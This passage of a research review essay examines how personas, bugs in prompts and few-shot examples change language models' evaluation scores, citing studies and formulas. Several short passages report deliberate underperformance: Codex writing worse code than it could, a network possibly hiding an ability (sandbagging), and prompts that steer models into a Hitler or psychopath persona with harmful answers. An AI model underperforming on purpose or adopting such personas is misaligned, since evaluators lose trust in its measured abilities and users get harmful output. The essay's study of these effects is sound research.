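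The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages. They add that voting only removes errors, so it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond every human expert. Even so, an evaluator cannot use the skill of the best author in the training data as an upper bound on a model's score.

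### Code that follows buggy code

If models infer an author's skill, they should write worse code after reading bad code. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported this for Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. When a user's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex tended to suggest code that looked good but was incorrect. Chen and colleagues called this misalignment rather than incompetence, because Codex was capable of writing the better code that the user wanted.

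*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code after both clean and buggy prompts, but the difference in correctness between the two conditions grew with size. Author inference would predict this if larger models are better both at programming and at recognising a careless programmer. The result also means that a more capable model can have a larger elicitation gap.

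A bug may also lower the score simply by making the task harder, because the model has to detect the problem and write around it instead of continuing clean code. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four small code models on half-written programs. On one set of problems, they solved 41% to 55% when the given half was sound, and only 0.5% to 3% when it contained a potential bug. The most common completions often stayed the same when the bug was introduced. A model that had inferred a worse programmer should have written something different, so in these cases it probably failed to detect the bug.

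A cleaner experiment would put the bugs in a function that the new code does not use. If the new code still got worse, the difficulty of working around a bug could not explain it. The Codex result is also weak evidence about current assistants, because OpenAI trained Codex only to predict text, whereas developers now train models to write working code.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

A prompt can state that the author is skilled rather than imply it. Andreas cites an early success by Lin and colleagues on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and gave examples on unrelated questions raised this to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. The helpful prompt combined a persona,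 a stated aim and truthful examples, so the persona alone may account for little of the improvement.

Salewski and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, found that models did better on a question when they impersonated an expert in its subject than when they impersonated an expert in something else. When told to act as people of different ages in a simple gambling task, the models also reproduced some of the ways human exploration changes with age. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, point out that the 2023 study had no condition without a persona. The difference between experts could therefore mean that impersonating the wrong expert lowers the score, rather than that impersonating the right one raises it.

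Later studies included a no-persona condition, and most found that personas helped little on factual questions. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas with nine open models from four families on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. None of the personas significantly improved accuracy over using no persona, and some lowered it. Personas from the question's field did only slightly better than others, though in the direction the inference account would predict.

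Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best persona for each question would raise accuracy significantly, but methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than chance. Most of the apparent gain is probably luck, because if a model's answer to a hard question varies at random between prompts, at least one of 162 personas will almost certainly produce the right option.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested skill more directly. On 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they gave nine open models personas with different levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, and with broader or narrower expertise. If a model infers skill from such descriptions, its accuracy should rise with the level of education. It sometimes did, but the effects were often inconsistent or negligible. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. Irrelevant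 details such as a name or a favourite colour could lower accuracy by almost 30 points. This drop is hard to explain as inference about skill, because a favourite colour is no evidence of how well someone does mathematics.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a clearer loss on MMLU, where accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. The theory predicts the opposite order, because a longer description of an expert should be stronger evidence of skill. Personas did improve other results, such as refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark, which a "safety monitor" persona raised from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

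Almost any persona improved the reasoning, coding and science scores of two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Expert personas had no clear advantage over unrelated ones. The extra text may have prompted more reasoning, regardless of what it said about the author.

### Expert personas on open-ended tasks

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for an expert to say more than a novice would. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested personas on real users' requests, such as writing a clinical guideline as a cardiologist. They compared each request with a version that removed only the persona, so both had the same fixed rules on matters such as length and format. A second model marked the answers against a checklist, and a program checked whether they followed the rules. The table shows how the persona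 changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Correctness in the field | Expert depth | Following the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.6 | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +9.1 | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.5 | +1.0 | −30.1 |

Expert depth, which includes setting priorities and noticing unusual cases, improved in seven of the eight models when they were given a persona, so a persona can bring out knowledge that a plain request does not. Size does not explain the differences between models, since the smallest Qwen model (4 billion parameters) and the largest both gained almost 20 points. Post-training may explain them better.

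All eight models broke more of the format rules when they had a persona. This may be because cardiologists rarely write guidelines without commas, so a model that imitates one more closely will be worse at avoiding commas. Whatever the cause, an answer that contains more expertise could score lower on a benchmark with strict format rules. Ji and colleagues also note that several earlier studies, including one by Basil and colleagues (2025), found that personas had small and unpredictable effects on benchmark accuracy. The results from Ji and colleagues are compatible with this, because a persona may change how much of its knowledge a model uses in a long answer without changing which option it picks on a test.

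### Weak evidence or an author already fixed

One explanation consistent with author inference is that the sentence "You are an expert in biology" may be weak evidence of expertise, because anyone can write it and experts rarely begin that way. If it is only 1.5 times as likely to precede an expert's text as anyone else's, the score in the example above rises from 0.45 to just 0.47.

Alternatively, post-training may already have fixed the author as competent. Suppose experts have a weight of 0.98 before the evaluator adds a persona, and the other two types have 0.01 each. The score is then already 0.89, and evidence that favours experts by a factor of ten raises it by only one percentage point.

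Stronger evidence of skill, such as a series of excellent worked answers, could distinguish the two explanations. It should help a great deal if the persona was merely weak evidence, and very little if the author was already fixed. Aali and colleagues found that better demonstrations added almost nothing once a prompt asked for reasoning. This result fits a fixed author better, but it would also fit a model that does not know the remaining answers. Neither explanation accounts for why longer expert personas lowered MMLU scores, so a persona must also affect the model in ways unrelated to skill.

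### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop the idea of a fixed author into a general account of AI assistants. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, and its traits largely determine how the system behaves.

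Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal states that tracks how much the current character resembles an assistant. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful, professional humans. The same direction exists in the base models, so post-training did not create it. If the default character is already close to a competent professional, telling the model it is an expert should add little.

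This default depends on the format of the prompt. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers. The model treated it as a line in a programming notebook and continued the file. An evaluator who leaves out the chat format may therefore be testing a different author from the one users meet.

Marks and colleagues also discuss the view that post-training mainly elicits abilities a model already has. A base model may be able to write high-quality code but often write worse code, because much of the code in its training data is worse. Post-training would then make the model more likely to write as better programmers do. They consider the evidence mixed, and they expect this view to become less accurate as developers use more compute for post-training.

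Marks and colleagues' account also helps in interpreting mistakes. If a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Likewise, a model's wrong answer may come from the character it is playing or from a limit of the network. A different persona could correct only the first kind of mistake. Marks and colleagues think that odd errors, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", usually come from limits of the network.

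It is unclear how complete this account is. At one extreme, the network might have aims of its own and merely play the Assistant, and at the other, it might be a neutral simulator, with all goals belonging to the characters. This matters for sandbagging because changing the character might reveal an ability that the Assistant is hiding, but if the network itself is holding back, it could do so under any persona.

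When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *the persona selection model*, a commenter objected that much of the evidence would have fitted the account whatever the results. One of the essay's main examples is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to express harmful aims on unrelated topics. According to the essay, the training makes malicious characters more probable. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know little about security, so the account would also have seemed to be confirmed if the model had stayed harmless.

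One of the essay's authors answered that the code contained vulnerabilities inserted for no apparent reason, which suggests malice. The author also pointed to a model that learned to use outdated bird names and then began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The commenter accepted that this case is harder to explain away but reasonably asked for surprising predictions made in advance. The prediction that accuracy should rise with a persona's level of education could have failed, and the results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues support it only weakly.

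Another commenter quoted the scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a base model can simulate any author, and assistant training hard-codes the author's properties. Further training on long tasks then gradually distorts this identity instead of switching the model to another character from the pretraining data. If so, evaluators could infer less and less from the range of human authors about what a heavily trained model can do.

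### Inference or role-play

A prompt can also suggest a persona without naming it. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models questions with answers that matched the life of Adolf Hitler. Each answer was harmless by itself, such as one saying that the speaker came from a part of Austria near the German border. With enough of them, Llama 3.3 70B gave Hitler's name as its own. The average rating of its answers to five unrelated questions for alignment with human values also fell, from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the rating fell from about 91 to 74.

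Formatting could switch the persona on and off. Berczi and colleagues put tags around the biographical answers and mixed them with untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered tagged questions as Hitler and stayed closer to the assistant on untagged ones. When they tagged the assistant's answers instead, the pattern reversed. A model can associate different authors with different formats in the same prompt.

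Berczi and colleagues interpret these results as Bayesian inference about personas, but an instruction-tuned model might also treat the list of answers as a request to play a part. Their early observations point to both, since the model sometimes seemed aware that it was imitating someone and sometimes showed no sign of this. Fine-tuning on old bird names had changed a model's apparent century, but putting up to 90 examples of them in the prompt had no such effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only call up a persona that is coherent and common in the pretraining data. The bird-name result also shows that examples in a prompt cannot always replace fine-tuning on the same examples.

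*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* makes deliberate role-play a less likely explanation. The prompt contained nonsensical questions, each answered with one of two options, and only the answers differed between personas. The questions were unrelated in meaning to the safety questions that followed, yet the models inferred the earlier persona and acted on it. A model seems unlikely to have recognised such a list as a request to play a particular character.

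For a capability test, the distinction matters less than whether the persona changes the score. Both studies measured identity or safety, and neither varied the author's skill. A test of skill could use the same method, pairing the same questions with a novice's answers in one prompt and an expert's in another, then comparing accuracy on unrelated problems.

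## Whether examples locate a known task or teach a new one

If an expert's answers in a prompt raise a model's score on unrelated problems, those answers cannot have taught the model how to solve the problems. The demonstrations in an ordinary few-shot prompt are harder to interpret because they come from the same task as the test questions. They may only show the model which task to do, or also teach it something about how to do it.

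Whether examples locate a known task or teach a new one affects what a score measures. Suppose a model scores 40% zero-shot and 70% with ten examples. If the examples only located a task it already knew, a clearer instruction might also bring it to 70%. If they taught it a rule, part of the 30-point gain comes from information that the evaluator put in the prompt. Users would then get worse results without that information, and might get better ones with a hundred good examples.

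### Early evidence that examples locate tasks

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that few-shot prompts mostly locate tasks the model already knows. They reasoned that a few pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French, so GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pretraining. If so, a good prompt with no examples should work as well as a few-shot prompt. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two versions of GPT-3, which they took to have 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

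| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

On the larger model, the plain labels alone beat ten examples in OpenAI's format, and adding ten examples to the labels raised the score by only 0.1 points. A single example lowered the score because GPT-3 sometimes treated it as the start of a story and the next sentence as its continuation. But OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat, so more examples may have helped. Translation also suits their argument unusually well because so much of the necessary knowledge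 has to come from pretraining.

A year later, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave this view broader support. It replaced the answer in each demonstration of a few-shot prompt with one picked at random, so a review praising a film might be labeled "negative". The tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by at most about 5 points, and on average by 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

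Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from another source, most of the scores they compared fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. This fits the inference account, because a film review followed by "positive" or "negative" still indicates that the task is sentiment classification, even if the label is wrong. Scores also rose little beyond eight demonstrations.

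However, random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a new rule. In a dataset with two classes, about half of the random labels are correct, so they do not consistently support any alternative to their usual meaning. When Min and colleagues made all the labels wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

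### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two processes task recognition and task learning. A model that only recognises the task ignores which label belongs to which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels, which allow both recognition and learning, and the second had random labels, which allow only recognition. The third used arbitrary numbers as labels and left out any description of the task. They reassigned the numbers for each prompt, so a model could work out the assignment only from the demonstrations. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

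Pan and colleagues found that with random labels, accuracy was roughly the same for all model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, but large models improved steadily with more. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well as they did with correct labels. The largest LLaMA model also improved but still did worse than it did with correct labels.

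This is a very limited kind of learning. With two classes there are only two ways to assign the numbers, so a model that can already distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones needs only one bit of information from the demonstrations. Learning what makes a review favourable would take far more. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining, which they say could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Scores rose more slowly on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

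Flipped labels are a stricter test, because the model has to go against what the labels mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the demonstrations but kept the correct labels for scoring, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50%. With 16 demonstrations per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Small models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

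These results are compatible with the small effect of random labels that Min and colleagues found, since most of the models they tested had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Large models can evidently use consistent pairings of inputs and labels. In terms of Bayes' rule, the demonstrations can outweigh a strong prior for the labels' usual meaning.

Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning improved accuracy with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model, but it made the models worse at following flipped labels. Measured against the original labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed flipped labels well. Still, if a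 benchmark uses a familiar word in an unusual sense, a post-trained model may keep to the familiar sense despite the demonstrations. An explicit definition might then raise the score more than further examples.

Later studies confirmed that labels matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse on tasks where they had beaten chance with normal labels. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the abilities to recognise known tasks and learn new ones compete during pretraining, and that models do worse at in-context learning when this competition is stronger. However, a classification test with relabelled classes cannot show whether a model can learn a task absent from its training data.

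### From memorised tasks to new ones

To test that, researchers need to know every task in the training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, arranged this by training small transformers on nothing but linear regression. Each task is a list of eight coefficients $\mathbf{w}$. An example consists of eight random numbers $\mathbf{x}$ and an output

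$$y = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The transformer sees up to 16 such examples and has to predict each output from the examples before it.

The researchers drew a fixed pool of $M$ tasks from a normal distribution. Every training sequence used a task from this pool with new inputs and noise. They then tested the transformer on tasks from the pool and on newly drawn ones.

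Two ideal predictors show what the transformer might do. The first assumes that the task must be one of the $M$ in the pool. It averages their coefficients, weighting each task by how well it fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, \mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big).$$

This is Bayes' rule with an equal prior on every task in the pool, and it gives the lowest possible training loss. On a new task, though, it can only choose or blend memorised ones. The second predictor assumes that the task could be any draw from the normal distribution. It works out the coefficients from the examples by ridge regression, a standard method that fits a linear rule while keeping the coefficients small:

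$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}.$$

The rows of $\mathbf{X}$ are the inputs seen so far, and $\mathbf{y}$ contains their outputs. Ridge regression does slightly worse on the pool but is the best possible method on new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues also found that more training on the same pool made the transformer's predictions more like ridge regression if the pool was above a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and less like it if the pool was below that threshold.

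The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 coefficients to 65,000 for 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the transformer cannot have succeeded just because it had already seen a task similar to each new one.

Above the threshold, examples teach the transformer a rule it has never seen. It learns the rule by departing from the predictor that would minimise its training loss, which is why Raventós and colleagues call its behaviour non-Bayesian. The result also suggests that the networks trained on GINC, the artificial language described earlier, failed on unseen concepts because their training data contained very few concepts. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a real corpus into tasks, so nobody can check whether a language model is above such a threshold.

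### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayes' rule twice to explain why training would produce a predictor that fits the training data less well. It applies the rule first to the tasks in a prompt, then to the two strategies that a network might learn in training, a memorising predictor $M$ and a generalising predictor $G$. Training starts from a prior that favours simple strategies and gradually gives more weight to the strategy that fits the data better.

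In their model, a network trained for $N$ steps on $D$ tasks makes the prediction

$$h = \sigma(\eta)\, M + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\, G, \qquad \eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the log odds in favour of memorising, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. $\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the average training loss compared with generalising. The last term is a penalty for the extra complexity of memorising, which requires storing all $D$ tasks:

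$$\Delta K(D)^{\beta} = \log 2 \cdot \big(K_M(D)^{\beta} - K_G(D)^{\beta}\big).$$

$K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor and measuring the compressed size. They calculated $\Delta L$ directly and fitted the three remaining quantities to the network's predictions. Of these, $\alpha$ determines how quickly additional training loses its value as evidence, $\beta$ sets how strongly complexity counts against a predictor, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence from the loss.

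They tested the model on linear regression, on a classification task and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn. For each of 72 combinations of setting and network, they trained 11 networks on different numbers of tasks, fitted the three quantities to 80% of the results and checked the model on the rest. The model accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the regression predictions and did nearly as well in the other settings. It needed no access to the networks' weights.

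The formula also predicts when a network will switch from generalising to memorising. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives

$$(N^*)^{1-\alpha} = \frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}.$$

Solving for $N^*$, the number of training steps before the switch, raises the right-hand side to the power $1/(1-\alpha)$. Because this power is greater than 1, a larger pool of tasks delays the switch more than proportionally. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple $N^*$, even with $\Delta L$ unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this pattern in the urn setting, and also that behaviour changes fastest near the switch. The last two switches, however, did not come when the formula predicted. Networks with wider layers memorised more, which the model represents with a smaller $\beta$.

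On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may only be the number of tasks above which the switch takes longer than anyone trains. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors during training, but approached the memorising one faster. Both task counts are much smaller than the thresholds in the earlier study, so the runs do not establish what happens above those thresholds. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that with enough tasks, the two predictors become so similar that the switch might never happen.

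The close fit also depends on some favourable choices. The settings have only two plausible strategies, and the fit covers only sequences from tasks in the training pool. In three of the classification conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get good results.

In November 2026, Turnbull and Simon offered a simpler explanation in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They studied the same regression problem with kernel regression, which compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity and does not learn new features. It also generalised first and memorised later. They show that the generalising solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. Generalising to new tasks is therefore a form of underfitting that a model passes through on the way to memorising.

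Their theory also implies that statistical irregularities in the pool of tasks matter more than the number of tasks. Memorising relies on these irregularities, and a larger pool usually has fewer of them. Turnbull and Simon trained transformers on pools of 256 tasks from which they had removed one irregularity, the excess or shortage of extreme values compared with a normal distribution. These transformers kept generalising throughout training, whereas those trained on ordinary pools of the same size began to memorise. In a smaller problem, a network with fixed features learned to handle new tasks after training on only four carefully chosen ones. Both results concern linear regression, but they are a reason to be cautious about applying a threshold number of tasks to language.

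### Task representations inside language models

Researchers can also look for a representation of the task inside a language model. They run the model on a prompt with demonstrations, copy part of its internal state and insert it while the model reads a question with no demonstrations. If the model then does the task, the copied state must carry information about the task. Work from 2023 named such states task vectors and function vectors.

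*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that inserting task representations formed from demonstrations restores accuracy on zero-shot prompts. This supports the locating view for simple tasks. If a state copied from a few country–capital pairs lets the model answer for other countries, the capitals must come from the weights. The result does not rule out learning, since a model could also store a newly learned rule in its internal state. The paper also reports that models spread the information more widely in more complicated tasks, such as those that chain several steps, so a single copied state may miss part of what the demonstrations contributed.

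*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two processes to attention heads, the transformer components that carry information between tokens. An evaluator with access to a model's weights might eventually use such methods to tell whether a few-shot gain came from recognition or learning, which can't be determined from a score alone.

### Whether in-context learning counts as learning

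Whether examples teach a model a new task depends partly on how learning is defined. Under a standard definition from learning theory, a system learns if it will probably reach a low error rate given enough examples. De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning meets this definition, even though the model relies on prior knowledge and does not explicitly store what it observes.

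De Wynter then tested four language models on nine families of artificial tasks built from formal languages, with 0 to 100 examples in the prompt. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and the models' scores converged. This is better evidence of learning than a test with relabelled film reviews, because the analysis accounted for memorisation and prompt wording. But defining learning only as low error leaves open whether a model acquired the rule or assembled it from operations it had already learned.

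For an evaluator, the difference between these last two possibilities matters less than whether the examples supplied something an instruction could not. If they did, the score depends on the quality and number of the examples.

### Few-shot scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

If demonstrations only locate tasks the model has already learned, a few-shot score on a familiar task should level off after a handful of examples and hardly change when their labels are wrong. A good instruction should work as well without any examples. Newer results on familiar benchmarks mostly fit these predictions. For example, Aali and colleagues gained almost nothing from better demonstrations once a prompt asked for reasoning. On an unfamiliar task, more demonstrations should help little, because they can at best lead the model to the most similar task it has already learned. A low score would then be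 close to the best that any number of examples could produce.

The teaching view predicts the same small gains on familiar tasks, where the model has little left to learn, so results on familiar benchmarks can't be used to choose between the two views. The views differ on unfamiliar tasks. If examples teach the task, the score should keep rising as an evaluator adds correct ones, and wrong labels should lower it substantially. The same model could then score far lower with five examples than with a hundred. In the results with arbitrary labels, regression and formal languages, performance does improve as examples are added, though mostly on simple rules.

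In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, how much a model can learn from examples depends on how it was trained. Two models with equal scores on familiar tasks could differ greatly on unfamiliar ones, and longer training on a narrow set of tasks could raise scores on familiar tasks while lowering them on unfamiliar ones. A model between the two strategies would also make a characteristic mistake on new tasks, giving answers that lean towards a task it has memorised. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly relates performance to prompt length and to how far the tested task is from the pretraining tasks.

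An evaluator can find out whether examples locate a known task or teach a new one by running the same few-shot prompt with correct and with random labels. If the scores are about equal, the examples are probably locating the task, and it makes sense to work on the instructions next. If correct labels do much better and the score is still rising as examples are added, the evaluator should add more before treating the score as a measure of what the model can do. GPT-4o's gain of 21 points from 16 examples on images of materials could have come from either process, and a run with random labels would help to show which.

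## How many examples it takes to change a model's behaviour

When a score keeps rising with each added example, an evaluator needs to know how many more to try. On the inference account, that number depends on how improbable the behaviour is before the model reads any examples and how much evidence each example adds. Two groups of researchers have expressed this idea in formulas and fitted them to language models. The formulas work well for changes in what a model tends to do, but are less reliable for predicting how much examples can improve its performance on a hard task.

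### The belief dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, start from a target concept $c$, such as a particular persona, and its complement $c'$, which covers every other way of behaving. After the model reads a prompt $x$, the log odds of $c$ against $c'$ are the sum of the prior log odds, $b$, and the evidence from the $N$ demonstrations. For behaviour the model rarely shows, $b$ is negative. If the demonstrations were independent and equally informative, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Earlier studies found slower growth. The model's loss on the $n$-th demonstration falls towards a floor, and its height above that floor is roughly $A/n^{\alpha}$. Bigelow and colleagues add up these terms to get the total evidence:

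$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. This discount comes from observations of language models, whereas Bayes' rule would give $\alpha = 0$ for independent demonstrations. Wurgaft and colleagues used the same discount in their account of training, where $N$ was the number of training steps.

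The model also covers activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding a vector to a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. Researchers can obtain the vector by subtracting the average state on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set, and they multiply it by a strength $m$, which is negative when they want less of the behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log odds of a concept are a linear function of the internal state. Adding $m$ times a fixed vector then shifts the log odds by $a \cdot m$, where $a$ is a constant, whatever the prompt contains. The complete formula is

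$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = a \cdot m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Steering therefore acts like a change in the prior. The crossover point $N^*$ is the number of demonstrations at which the two concepts have equal weight. Setting the log odds to zero gives

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a \cdot m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose that $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with no steering. The log odds are then $-4 + \sqrt{N}$, and $N^*$ is 16.

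| Demonstrations | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 |

An evaluator who stopped at 4 demonstrations would miss the behaviour. On a test of yes-or-no questions at temperature zero, the model would not show the behaviour until the prompt contained more than 16 demonstrations.

A stronger prior against the behaviour delays the crossover more than proportionally. With $b = -8$, the probability is only 0.02 after 16 demonstrations, and $N^*$ is 64. In the original example, steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers $N^*$ from 16 to 4.

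Bigelow and colleagues describe the resulting change in behaviour as sudden, but how sudden it looks depends partly on the scale of the horizontal axis. In the example with $b = -4$, the probability rises fairly steadily, by about 2 to 3 percentage points per demonstration, until about the 25th, and the rise looks abrupt only on a logarithmic scale. With $b = -8$, the curve starts slowly even on a linear scale, so a short test would give less warning of the later rise.

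### Tests on personas and relabelled sentiment

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and also on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used five datasets of yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three represent the personas of a psychopath, a narcissist and a Machiavellian, and two represent moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions answered as the persona would answer, followed by a new question. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the rest, so a model could not succeed by always agreeing.

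For each number of demonstrations and each steering strength, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts. They fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ separately for each combination of model and dataset, using 725 of these averages. To check the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results for them. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. The other two models gave similar results, although the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was lower, at 0.91.

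Another test used sentences from financial news, with the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" rotated so that each took on another's meaning. Llama needed substantially more demonstrations to follow the new labels than to adopt a persona, and the correlation was 0.96. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after only a few demonstrations. If this holds for larger models in general, tests with few examples will miss less of this behaviour in them.

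High correlations are easier to reach here than they may seem, because many of the curves rise from near 0 to near 1. Bigelow and colleagues also chose behaviours that they expected models to show almost every time within 128 demonstrations. The correlation was 0.87 for some other traits, which the model already tended to show.

The check also didn't test whether the formula can extrapolate from a few shots to many, which an evaluator who has tried only four shots would need it to do. Bigelow and colleagues left out steering strengths but kept the full range of demonstrations, so they predicted each new curve after fitting the formula to similar curves that ran to 128 shots. Since all four parameters come from fitting, the formula can't predict $N^*$ for a new model and behaviour without some measurements of that behaviour.

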